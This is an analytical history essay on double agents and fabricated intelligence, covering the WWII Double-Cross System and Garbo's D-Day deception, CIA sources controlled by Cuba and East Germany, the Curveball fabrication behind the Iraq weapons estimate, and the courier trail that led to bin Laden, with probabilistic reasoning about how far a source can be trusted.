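During the Second World War MI5, Britain's domestic security service, took over Germany's spies in Britain. MI5 says it turned 120 German agents. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that approved what they told Berlin. He described the method in an official report in 1945, which he was allowed to publish only much later, as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*. In it, Masterman (1972) claims that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

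The British first had to catch the spies. After the fall of France in June 1940, travellers could enter Britain legitimately only through Sweden or Portugal, which made them easier to check. Germany often gave its early spies the name of an emergency contact, who was almost always already working for the British. The British were also reading German Enigma messages. Cowden explains in *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* that they used these decrypts, known as Ultra, to identify and arrest more agents.

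A captured agent had to get back in touch with Germany quickly, since a long silence would look suspicious. But he might have arranged a secret signal to show he was under duress. MI5 therefore altered small things in his first messages, such as the way he wrote the date, in case one of them was the signal. If MI5 needed more time to question him, it could send one message and then pretend his radio had broken down.

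The next step was to build the agent's reputation, mostly by giving the Germans true information. From January 1941 Masterman's Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross, met every week to decide which facts the agents could release. An agent whom the Germans told to report on factories in Wolverhampton went there if possible and looked around as a real spy would, so that he would not get local details wrong. The committee weighed the harm each release might do against what the agent might achieve later, and Masterman thought the harm had usually been small.

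The British could then use decrypts to see whether Berlin had received a report and believed it. German questions and payments were also useful signs. The Germans sent their agents in Britain about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945, which in effect paid for the operation. Their questions also showed what they did not know and what they were planning.

For years MI5 did not dare to believe that it controlled every German agent in Britain. It feared that an unknown spy might contradict the agents it controlled, so it passed few falsehoods. Masterman thought this caution had wasted opportunities, because it was remarkably hard to shake the Germans' faith in their agents. The British once made a double agent commit crude blunders, hoping that the Germans would spot him and form a false idea of how a controlled agent behaved, but the Germans went on trusting him. When agents reported preparations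 to invade Norway and no invasion followed, the Germans could suppose that the Allies had changed their plans or had fooled an honest agent with dummy landing craft.

German officers also had reasons not to examine their agents too closely. Each member of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, could recruit and run his own agents, and his prestige and probably his income depended on them. When an agent came under suspicion, the officer who ran the agent was therefore usually the agent's strongest defender.

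Masterman warned that the British had been extraordinarily lucky and should not expect to be so again. The Americans nevertheless did the same on a smaller scale in France, with the same decrypts and British training. In July 1944 they arrested Juan Frutos, a Spaniard who had spied for the Abwehr in Cherbourg since 1935, and within three weeks he was transmitting again under their control. His messages had always been short, so his new handlers lengthened them gradually. By the spring of 1945 the Americans were running about fifteen controlled agents in France and Germany. Cowden found that the spread of these agents persuaded the Germans that they had France covered, so they concentrated on supporting a network that the Allies controlled.

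### Garbo and the invasion of France

The most valuable double agent, Juan Pujol, began as a fabricator. A Spaniard who hated Nazism, he approached the British three times in 1941 and was turned away. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid to send him to London, but went to Lisbon instead. There he wrote reports on Britain using a guidebook and magazines, and once told the Germans that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. According to HistoryNet, some of the convoys he invented were so close to real ones that the British, who read his reports in intercepted German messages, searched for a spy at home. He reached London in April 1942, where MI5 gave him the code name GARBO.

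Pujol and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories, among them a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet American sergeant. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one sub-agent reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 had the letter containing this report postmarked before the landings but timed it to arrive after them. The Germans regretted the delay and called Pujol's reports magnificent.

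In 1944 the Allies could not hide that they were about to invade northern France, so they tried to persuade the Germans that the main landing would come in the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, and that Normandy was a diversion. Masterman thought that German staff officers would discount gossip from ministers but draw their own conclusions from facts such as where divisions were stationed. The double agents therefore reported an army group in south-east England, the First United States Army Group, which was partly real and partly imaginary. Dummy landing craft and false radio traffic supported these reports. A German map of British-based forces from 15 May, which the Allies captured in Italy, shows how fully the Germans believed the deception. They also issued their commanders with coloured drawings of the badges of divisions that did not exist.

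Early on 6 June Garbo was to warn Madrid that troops were leaving for France, but too late for the Germans to act. The German operator was not listening at the agreed hour, and the missed message improved Garbo's reputation. On 9 June he sent Madrid a long report for the High Command. He claimed that the Allies had 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the landings, when they had about 50. He pointed out that no part of the army group in the south-east had fought in Normandy and concluded that the main attack was still to come.

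### What the Germans did

The day before Garbo's report, according to Thames & Hudson's *GARBO*, the High Command had authorised the 1st SS Panzer Division and the Fifteenth Army, which was guarding the Pas de Calais, to move to Normandy. After the report, Masterman writes, the 1st SS Panzer Division went to Ghent and the 116th Panzer Division to the Somme, both towards the Pas de Calais. An infantry division that already had orders to move turned back. Masterman reckoned that about seven divisions which the Allies had expected to face in Normandy stayed in the Pas de Calais for a fortnight. MI5 puts the number at two armoured and 19 infantry divisions, which stayed through July and August.

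The timing makes it hard to say how much of this was Garbo's doing. On 9 June itself, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel told another German army that the High Command expected a big landing further up the coast within days. A Japanese attaché in Berlin reported the same expectation that day. The Germans evidently did not need Garbo's message to form this belief, but the message may have stopped them from abandoning it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports when he met the head of the High Command.

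The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier, whose book HistoryNet summarises, doubts that the deception mattered as much as its admirers suppose. She argues that Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the Fifteenth Army could not have reached Normandy in time anyway. She also argues that the Germans had expected an invasion in the Pas de Calais from the start, so Garbo at best strengthened an existing belief. Her second argument is convincing, but the first is weaker for the two panzer divisions, which did move that week, though over shorter distances.

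Masterman and MI5 both stood to gain from a success story, and Masterman wrote that he hoped publication would restore confidence in the secret service. But he did not credit his agents with the victory, and he thought it pointless to ask whether they or the false radio traffic had done more. The deception very probably changed where some German divisions went in June. It is much less certain that the landings would have failed without the deception, since that depends on how quickly those divisions could have reached the beachhead and what Allied aircraft would have done to them on the way.

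### Cuba and East Germany

The CIA later made mistakes like the Abwehr's. In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and disclosed that about four dozen of the CIA's agents in Cuba had been working for Fidel Castro's government. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012), reporting on a book by a veteran CIA analyst, says the deception had lasted almost three decades. Later in 1987, a Cuban television documentary confirmed much of this by showing 27 of the false agents and the communications equipment the CIA had given them.

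East Germany did the same. Markus Wolf, its foreign intelligence chief, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in the country had either been a double agent from the start or become one. Two officers of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, said in a 2009 book that they had detected every CIA operation in the country. These claims may be boasts, but Robert Gates, a former CIA director, agreed that double agents had duped the agency in both countries, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the problem had lasted over twenty years.

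These statements appear in the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, a report on an article by Benjamin Fischer, the former CIA historian who also doubted Tolkachev. Fischer claims that from 1961 to 1989 the CIA knew about East Germany only what Wolf wanted it to know. He overstates this, because American satellites, which Wolf did not control, could photograph the country's military bases. His claim is more plausible for information that only people could report, such as the government's plans.

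Fischer partly blames the CIA's dependence on volunteers. The Abwehr's weakness was instead its officers' great faith in agents they thought they had discovered themselves. They rarely took the promising recruits the British dangled in front of them.

### Tainted reports in Washington

After Aldrich Ames betrayed the CIA's real agents in Moscow, the KGB knew who they were and how the CIA handled them. It could then offer replacements under its own control and have them pass on a mix of true and false information. In 1987 it sent Aleksandr Zhomov, who offered to explain how the KGB had caught the lost agents. The CIA paid him an estimated $1 million. Fischer thinks Zhomov's real task was to protect Ames.

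The CIA sometimes knew or suspected that its sources were controlled. In October 1995 its director, John Deutch, announced that the agency's Inspector General had confirmed that readers of some of its most sensitive reports had not known the sources were under KGB control, or that the CIA suspected they were (Deutch (1995), in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*). By the Washington Free Beacon's count, 35 reports came from double agents and 60 from suspected ones between 1986 and 1994. According to The Independent, some of this material went into "blue border" reports, which officers delivered by hand to a president.

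The CIA's rules allowed it to circulate information from a double agent if the report clearly identified the source as one. A reader could then ask why the KGB wanted Washington to believe the information. Without the label, officials treated the reports as if they came from honest sources, although the officers who sent them knew they did not. Fischer says the CIA defended its use of the double agents by saying they had supplied some good intelligence. That was probably true, but a controlled source needs to supply good intelligence to deceive.

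The Inspector General recommended holding twelve officers responsible. Eleven had already retired, and Deutch said he would have dismissed two of them. Deutch had the National Intelligence Council set up an independent review of sensitive human reporting, and had analysts and counterintelligence officers help vet agents from the beginning of each case.

It is unclear how much harm the reports did. In December of that year, according to The Spokesman-Review, Deutch said the effect had varied from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin". He had reason to put it mildly, since he was trying to acknowledge a scandal while defending his clandestine service. Fischer had his own dispute with the agency, which he sued in 1996.

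### True details from a distrusted source

An intelligence service can also protect a secret by leaking it through sources its opponent distrusts. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) reports that in 1962 Soviet and Cuban planners passed accurate details of the missile deployment to Cuban exile groups in Miami, which the CIA did not regard as credible. Cuban intelligence also held back some 17,000 private letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, then let them reach Miami in late September. The CIA ignored all this, as the planners had expected.

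If analysts treat a channel as worthless, they give its reports a likelihood ratio of about 1 whatever the reports contain. Discrediting a channel can also damage good sources. An honest refugee who describes a long trailer under canvas will sound like someone repeating a rumour from Miami.

The evidence for the trick is thin. Hansen relies on one former Cuban intelligence officer, Domingo Amuchastegui, and notes that his was then the only published account by such a person. Clark's *Soviet Deception and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2021) repeats the story from Hansen, so it does not corroborate it. A deliberate leak would also be odd in an operation whose Soviet commanders would not mention the deployment even in coded messages. If the leaks did happen, they probably made only a small difference. The CIA already distrusted missile reports that no photograph confirmed, and its analysts still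 picked out the few agents who were right about San Cristóbal.

### Restoring confidence in a source

Corroboration helps only if the second source is outside the enemy's control. If two sources like the one in the example each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being controlled, and both report an attack, the ratios multiply to about 70. If one enemy service would control either both or neither, the combined ratio stays at about 8, and more agents under the same service would add nothing. The Germans were in this position in 1944. Agents including Garbo and a Polish officer code-named BRUTUS seemed to confirm one another, but one committee had approved all their messages.

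The British worried about OSTRO, a German agent in Portugal or Spain who invented reports from sources he claimed to have in England. MI5 did not control him, and he might have guessed by luck that the Allies would land in Normandy. Masterman's committee considered several schemes for getting rid of him, but none worked.

A test can also reduce the doubt if a controlled source would find it hard to pass. The best question is one whose true answer would seriously harm the enemy and which the questioner can check. Suppose an honest source would pass such a test 80 per cent of the time and a controlled one 10 per cent. A pass cuts the chance of control from 10 per cent to about 1.4, and the ratio for a report of an attack recovers from 8 to about 38. The CIA tested Tolkachev in this way when it asked whether his papers would do grave damage to the Soviet Union.

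Easier tests can increase trust in a controlled agent. After the landings, the Germans checked Garbo's reports against prisoners from the units that had reached France, found them accurate, and concluded that he was also right about the units still in England, many of which were imaginary. Harder questions were sometimes too difficult for the British to answer. The Germans asked an agent code-named FATHER for information so sensitive that MI5 could find no safe and plausible reply, and in 1943 it had to arrange a posting overseas for him.

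The most reliable check is to read the messages of the service that may be running the source, or to recruit one of its officers. The British did the first with Ultra, and the KGB did the second with Ames. Washington learned the truth about its Cuban agents only when Aspillaga defected. Such access can itself be a deception, as Zhomov's offer showed, but a service that can read its enemy's internal messages does not have to rely on what any one agent tells it.

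The Germans came close to gaining such access in 1944. ARTIST, a German intelligence contact who was helping the British, had realised that one of their best double agents was under British control, and he knew enough to endanger Garbo too. In early May the British learned that the Germans had lured ARTIST out of Portugal and taken him to Germany. MI5 shut down the agent he knew best and waited to see what he would say under interrogation. The invasion began a month later, before the Germans had worked out the case, and at the end of July they told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

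## Curveball and the Iraq weapons estimate

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, a refugee whom American intelligence code-named Curveball, invented a story that Saddam Hussein's government was brewing germ weapons in trucks. His story became the main basis for a confident American claim that Iraq had biological weapons. The tests that expose a source controlled by an enemy service may not catch a fabricator, because no such service is directing him. Saddam's government would hardly have planted such a story about itself, so Alwan's account did not look like enemy deception.

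After the war, the CIA found no evidence that anyone had directed Curveball. It looked particularly at the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that had brought the Americans other false informants. The Silberman-Robb Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, reported these findings in its *Case Study* (2005).

### What Alwan told the Germans

Alwan, a chemical engineer in his late twenties, flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum, saying he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. He soon changed his story, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (2005), based on interviews with about thirty current and former intelligence officials. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had led a team equipping trucks to produce biological agents, and he named six sites. He had worked at only one,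 a group of warehouses at Djerf al Nadaf, south-east of Baghdad. He helped the Germans build a model of it, which included a building that trucks could enter and leave at either end.

The story fitted what Western specialists already suspected. A UN inspector had speculated in 1992 that Iraq was hiding germ production in vehicles, and inspectors once stopped some suspicious trucks in Baghdad that turned out to be carrying ice cream. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and handwritten Iraqi notes found that year suggested officials had considered a mobile fermentation plant. A State Department analyst told investigators for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that American specialists had "a built-in bias" towards the idea of mobile factories because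 it matched their views about where such programmes were heading.

Several hundred Iraqi refugees were arriving in Germany each month. An American official who helped question about fifty of them said most of what they offered was garbage. With so many people who had a reason to tell a weapons story, one of them might well have described mobile factories even if none existed. Alwan's story was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed to analysts who considered his case by itself.

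### Reports at third hand

The BND would not let American officers question Alwan, saying he refused to talk to Americans and spoke no English. Relations between the BND and the CIA had been poor since the Cold War, and intelligence services rarely share their sources. BND officers interviewed him in a mixture of languages and wrote summaries in German, which a Defense Intelligence Agency team in Munich translated into English. The commission counted almost 100 reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated between January 2000 and September 2001, while the Senate committee received 112. All of them came from Alwan, so they could not corroborate one another.

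His claims also seem to have been exaggerated by the time they reached Washington. BND officers told the Los Angeles Times that he had never claimed to have seen anyone produce germ agents, and had only heard rumours of a 1998 accident that supposedly killed twelve technicians. In Washington he was described as an eyewitness to the accident. The Germans had an interest in shifting the blame, but some American testimony supports their account. In December 2003 the American officer who had handled the reports told the Senate committee that Alwan had never claimed his project produced biological agents. His agency retracted this a month later, and the officer said he had misread some reports in his haste.

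### Where the doubts stopped

Only one American official met Alwan before the war. In May 2000 the Germans allowed a doctor on loan to the CIA to take a blood sample, which might show whether he had been exposed to germs in the accident. They introduced the doctor as a German. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Alwan spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover.

In early 2001 the BND complained that Alwan was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The most specific warning came in 2001, when two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures of Djerf al Nadaf showed a wall across the path that Alwan said the trucks took. CIA analysts set the problem aside, speculating that Iraq had put up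 a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.

In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, asked a BND officer over lunch for access to Alwan. By Drumheller's account, the officer said that Alwan had suffered a breakdown and was probably a fabricator, but that the BND would deny this in public. Drumheller passed the warning on without much alarm, because he could not imagine that the case for Iraqi germ weapons depended on one man. That December one of Drumheller's officers argued with the CIA's leading analyst on the subject at a meeting called by an assistant to John McLaughlin, the deputy director. When the analyst said she had confirmed many of Alwan's details on the internet, Drumheller's officer replied that Alwan had got them there too. The assistant deferred to the analyst and wrote a summary that played down the officer's doubts.

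Drumheller says he warned McLaughlin about Curveball in person before Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to the United Nations, and warned George Tenet, the CIA's director, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin does not remember any such meeting, and Tenet denies that they discussed Curveball. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but found that the doubts had become milder as they moved up the agency and were put in writing. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders told Powell about them.

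Nobody had taken responsibility for deciding whether Alwan was honest. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human-source service regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the analysts to judge his reliability. They mainly checked whether his account was technically sound and consistent with other information, but an engineer could invent a workable design.

### The October 2002 estimate

In October 2002 the American agencies completed a national estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Thomas Fingar, who later supervised such estimates, says in *Reducing Uncertainty* that the agencies produced its 92 pages in less than three weeks. Earlier assessments had said that Iraq could have biological weapons. The new one stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had them, although Alwan had supplied nothing new for a year.

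The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile factories to multiple sources, but besides Alwan's hundred or so reports, the agencies had only one report each from three other people. One of them later recanted. Another came from the Iraqi National Congress, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002. But the agency never withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again in July. The estimate also called Alwan "credible", by which the analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible. A reader would naturally take the word as a judgement of his honesty.

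The BND and the Americans each treated the other's confidence in Alwan's story as corroboration. BND officers say their American colleagues repeatedly assured them that other sources had confirmed it, while the BND's official support for him reassured the Americans. A CIA summary also cited American contractors' replication of his design. The arms-control specialist Milton Leitenberg investigated and concluded that the contractors had apparently made only drawings, the Federation of American Scientists reported.

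Alwan's story also affected the judgement that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. That judgement rested mainly on satellite pictures of trucks at ammunition depots, but a CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence in it came from the biological case.

On 5 February 2003 Powell told the UN Security Council about the mobile factories, showed drawings of them and cited an eyewitness to the accident. He had spent days at the CIA trying to remove weak claims from the speech. A Defense Intelligence Agency official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of the sessions but did not realise that Powell was using that man's information.

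Critics suspected political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought the change in October 2002 suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly. The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence of this, but it relied heavily on analysts' denials that they had bent their judgements. A better reason to doubt that pressure started the biological error is that the agencies first raised their assessment of that threat in 2000, before Bush took office. Pressure could still help explain why the caveats disappeared two years later.

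### The aluminium tubes

The main evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme was its attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which had nothing to do with Alwan. American agencies learned of the attempt in 2001 and obtained samples from a shipment that had been bound for Iraq. Iraq said the tubes were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The CIA thought they were rotors for uranium centrifuges. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, disagreed, and the State Department's intelligence bureau sided with it.

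| Feature of the tubes | Why the CIA and its allies saw centrifuges | Why the dissenters saw rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | They thought its strength pointed to nuclear use | Fourteen countries had used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared it for its own |
| Dimensions | They resembled some old centrifuge designs | They matched Iraq's existing rocket exactly |
| Precision | It seemed excessive for a rocket | Inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when copying a design |
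| Price | Up to $17.50 each seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

The Energy Department also pointed out that centrifuges with these rotors would be so inefficient that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make enough material for one bomb a year.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as evidence that they would be. The useful question was which purpose better explained the order. Suppose a centrifuge designer had a one in twenty chance of choosing the exact dimensions of an Iraqi rocket, while a rocket engineer was almost certain to choose them. The match would then favour rockets by about 20 to 1. These figures are illustrative, but any plausible ones would also favour rockets.

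The army's rocket experts didn't recognize that the tubes matched Iraq's rocket because they didn't know its dimensions, which the Energy Department had published in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story and counted it as evidence for their own view. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so it should have had almost no effect on their judgment.

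The dissenters were wrong on some points. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still believed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The main reports, about Niger, turned out to rest on forged documents. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the overall conclusion, and it allowed that Iraq might be making a limited effort. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

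Alwan's lies corrupted the evidence about germ weapons, and analysts made the error worse by explaining away the wall. They had sound physical evidence about the tubes but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A better spy might have helped in both cases, but better analysis alone would have been enough to get the tubes right.

### The search of Djerf al Nadaf

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By the end of February they had carried out more than 550 unannounced inspections at about 350 sites, according to their report, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. On 8 February, three days after Powell's speech, a team searched Alwan's warehouse. Samples that Rocco Casagrande, an American microbiologist, took from the floor and walls contained no trace of germ agents. Another inspector saw that the building had no doors where Alwan had said the trucks went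 in and out, and that a solid wall about six feet high surrounded most of it.

The clean samples were weak evidence, since the supposed accident had happened more than four years earlier. The wall was much stronger evidence against Alwan. Satellite pictures showed it in 1997, the year he claimed to have helped assemble a truck there, and an inspector could now see that it was solid. Anyone who had worked at the site would have known about it.

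The visit changed nothing in Washington. CIA analysts already knew about the wall and had an explanation for it, and they expected mobile factories to be gone from any particular site. In a memorandum, the CIA had told a senior policymaker that earlier inspectors' years of fruitless searches showed the factories were "well hidden". By that reasoning, no fruitless search could count as evidence against the factories' existence. On 7 March Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council that his teams had seen food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment but had found no evidence of banned mobile production. The invasion began two weeks later.

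Alwan's story may not have been decisive either. On 4 February the doctor who had met him sent a written warning to a CIA superior, who replied that "this war is going to happen regardless". The superior later said he was only giving his opinion. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, some officials thought that uncertainty about Iraq's weapons was itself a reason for war, and exposing one false witness would not have removed it. Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in an article discussed in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) that the agencies' findings weakened the case for invading, because they thought Saddam unlikely to use such weapons against the United States unless it attacked him. Alwan helped Bush and Powell argue for the war, but it is much less clear that he changed Bush's decision. The false claims also left a distrust that still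 affected European governments in 2022.

After the invasion, investigators found that Alwan's office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the truck project had begun. Travel records showed he had been abroad at the time of the accident. The BND let a CIA officer question him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports that May. Iraqi records showed that in 1995 officials had considered mounting seed-handling machinery on trucks, a possible origin for his story.

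Alwan stood by his account until 2011, when he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had invented it and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam. The CIA had thought he wanted asylum. He may have wanted both, but by 2011 he had an obvious reason to give the nobler explanation.

### Could better analysis have found the truth?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* that critics of the estimate usually claim too much. According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of the book, he thought the real failure was that the agencies were too certain of their judgements, and he doubted that harder questions would have led them to revise those judgements substantially. Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden his programmes and obstructed inspectors, so it was reasonable to suspect that he still had something to hide.

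If this history alone justified odds of 3 to 1 that Iraq had kept some banned weapons, discarding Alwan's reports would return analysts to a probability of 75 per cent. They would be less confident but still wrong. To reach the right answer, they needed evidence that Iraq had secretly destroyed its stocks in 1991. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew of some of these decisions, and the commission thought doubts would have remained even if a spy had reached one of these advisers.

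Jervis's argument is strong for chemical and biological weapons but weaker for the nuclear programme. In December 2000, before the tubes appeared, the agencies correctly thought that Iraq had taken no major steps to revive it. Some human sources had also reported by 1998 that all nuclear work had stopped. If analysts had judged the tubes properly, they might have kept their earlier view.

A more cautious estimate might not have stopped the war. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis also argued that leaders want to believe their chosen policy is better in every respect and do not welcome analysts' doubts.

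His counterfactual concerns better analysis of the evidence the agencies had, but longer inspections could have added to that evidence. If months of free access would have given inspectors an 80 per cent chance of finding something where weapons existed, finding nothing would have cut the probability of weapons from 75 per cent to about 38 per cent. This assumes that analysts would have counted an empty site as evidence against the weapons. The inspectors had had less than four months when the invasion began.

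## How Osama bin Laden was located

American intelligence spent nearly ten years looking for Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, after the attacks of September 2001. It had no informant in his household and no recognisable photograph of him in hiding. Its analysts found his house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, by combining prisoners' statements with intercepted calls, surveillance and much inference. The CIA's *The Compound* (2022) explains that the agency learned early that he communicated through couriers, so it looked for one it could follow.

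| What the CIA concluded | How it knew | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A man called Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti was close to bin Laden | Told by prisoners, with some support from intercepted calls | Every prisoner denying it |
| He was still working for al-Qaeda | Partly told, partly inferred from senior prisoners' lies | His having retired, as they claimed |
| His real name | Told part of a family name in 2002, worked out the rest from 2007 | Nobody rereading the old file |
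| He was a particular man using a telephone in Pakistan | Observed, by matching recordings of his voice | No early recording, or no later call |
| He lived in a walled compound in Abbottabad | Observed, by following him | His noticing and moving away |
| Bin Laden lived there too | Inferred | The hidden family being someone else's |

### Naming the courier

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's detention programme (2014) reports that by January 2002 American intelligence was already monitoring a telephone number linked to a man nicknamed "Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti". In March the number turned up in the address book of a captured al-Qaeda figure, Abu Zubaydah, under "Abu Ahmad K.", and in April intercepts connected it to bin Laden's family. That June a prisoner in foreign custody, whom the CIA called Riyadh the Facilitator, said that al-Kuwaiti often travelled to see bin Laden.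 Another prisoner that summer described al-Kuwaiti as one of bin Laden's few close associates.

The most useful prisoner was Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative whom Kurdish authorities captured in northern Iraq in January 2004. He told the CIA it was well known that bin Laden was always with Abu Ahmad. He guessed that bin Laden had one or two guards and was living in a house with a family somewhere in Pakistan. This closely matched the household the Americans found in Abbottabad seven years later, but Ghul thought the most likely location was the Peshawar area, about 150 kilometres away.

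More senior prisoners gave the opposite account. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September 11 attacks, said al-Kuwaiti was a minor figure who had married in 2002 and retired. Abu Faraj al-Libi, who passed messages to and from bin Laden, swore to God that he had never heard of the man. In May 2007 CIA officers concluded that both were lying, and that al-Kuwaiti was therefore more likely to be important. They could infer this only because other prisoners had contradicted the two men.

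### From a nickname to an address

In 2002 a prisoner in foreign custody gave what he thought was part of al-Kuwaiti's real name. He also said that al-Kuwaiti had died in 2001. Intercepts, a clandestine source and other prisoners eventually showed that he had confused al-Kuwaiti with his dead brother, whose name he had given, according to the CIA's *Information on the Courier that Led to the UBL Operation* (2014), part of the agency's reply to the Senate committee.

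The breakthrough came in 2007, when analysts reread debriefings from 2002 and noticed the name Habib al-Rahman. They mapped his family and learned the courier's own name. The clue came from a prisoner, but it had been in government files for five years. Better analysis could have shortened the search, though perhaps not by the full five years, since some of the reports that corrected the prisoner's mistake arrived later.

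The CIA then had to find al-Kuwaiti. In May 2008 its headquarters advised against arresting him except as a last resort, because no prisoner had ever given the agency usable information on bin Laden's location. In 2009 analysts compared the voice of a man in Pakistan with recordings from the phone number they had monitored in 2001 and 2002, and concluded that he was al-Kuwaiti, who had stopped using that number in 2002. They could make the comparison only because American intelligence had recorded the calls before anyone knew how important he was.

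In mid-2010 the Americans overheard bin Laden's courier on the telephone and located the courier's home, according to officials cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bin Laden tape, photos release weighed by US*. The courier told the other caller that he was "with the same people as before". Analysts took this to mean that he was working for al-Qaeda again, but he could have meant old friends or another employer.

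### Competing explanations of the compound

The CIA had expected a small house from which it could follow the courier to bin Laden. Instead it found a compound worth about $1 million, whose two registered owners had no visible income. It had barbed wire, two sets of gates, opaque windows and apparently no telephone or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection. An official quoted in Truthout's *Bin Laden raid years in the making, minutes in execution* said the property was eight times larger than any other home in the area. Its outer walls were 12 to 18 feet high, and a seven-foot wall screened the third floor.

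*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) points out that most of this evidence could also have fitted a drug dealer, a rich recluse or another wanted terrorist. A drug dealer would have had good reason to build walls but would probably have wanted a telephone. A recluse who could afford the house would probably have had some visible source of money. But another senior al-Qaeda leader would have needed to build walls and avoid telephones just as bin Laden did, so those features had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for distinguishing between the two.

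The best evidence that bin Laden was in the compound was an extra family who never left it and whose existence the neighbours did not know about. The family's size and makeup matched what the CIA expected of bin Laden's, and two prisoners had guessed that his youngest wife, Amal, would be with him. The agency also checked the courier's identity against prisoners' descriptions. One had said that al-Kuwaiti seemed to mix Pakistani words into his Arabic, and a man in the compound had a speech impediment that gave the same impression. Another had said that al-Kuwaiti's first child was a daughter born in about 2002, which also matched. Each detail would have fitted many people, but few men would have matched all of them and the voice recordings.

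### Attempts at direct confirmation

Overhead cameras showed a man who regularly walked in the courtyard, but never clearly enough to identify him. The CIA also tried to obtain DNA by recruiting a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination programme in Abbottabad. It hoped his staff could get samples from the children in the compound to compare with DNA from bin Laden's relatives. The *Guardian* revealed the scheme in July 2011. As far as is publicly known, the programme produced no usable sample from the family.

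A DNA match would have greatly strengthened the case, but it would have shown only that bin Laden's children lived there, not that he did. The scheme also did lasting harm. Pakistan imprisoned Afridi, and people who learned of the scheme had a reason to distrust genuine vaccinators. In 2014 the White House said the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

A CIA official said afterward that the agency had "not one iota of direct evidence" that bin Laden was in the house before the raid. The official called bin Laden's presence the only conclusion that made sense of all the facts, but that was easier to say once the raid had confirmed it.

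### The probabilities given to Obama

In March 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound. The leader of the CIA team said up to 95 per cent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60. Most of the others said about 80, and some said 40 or even 30. They had all seen essentially the same intelligence. Morell attributed the differences to past experience, which in his case included the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50. He later called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, in a clip that WUSF (2014) broadcast.

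Friedman and Zeckhauser think the confusion was avoidable, because a range of probabilities is equivalent to a single figure when choosing an action. Suppose a gambler must draw a marble from one of two urns, one with 40 per cent red marbles and the other with 80 per cent, without knowing which is which. The chance of drawing red is 60 per cent, and the gambler should bet as if there were one urn with 60 per cent red marbles. By the same reasoning, four equally credible estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent are equivalent to a single estimate of 69 per cent.

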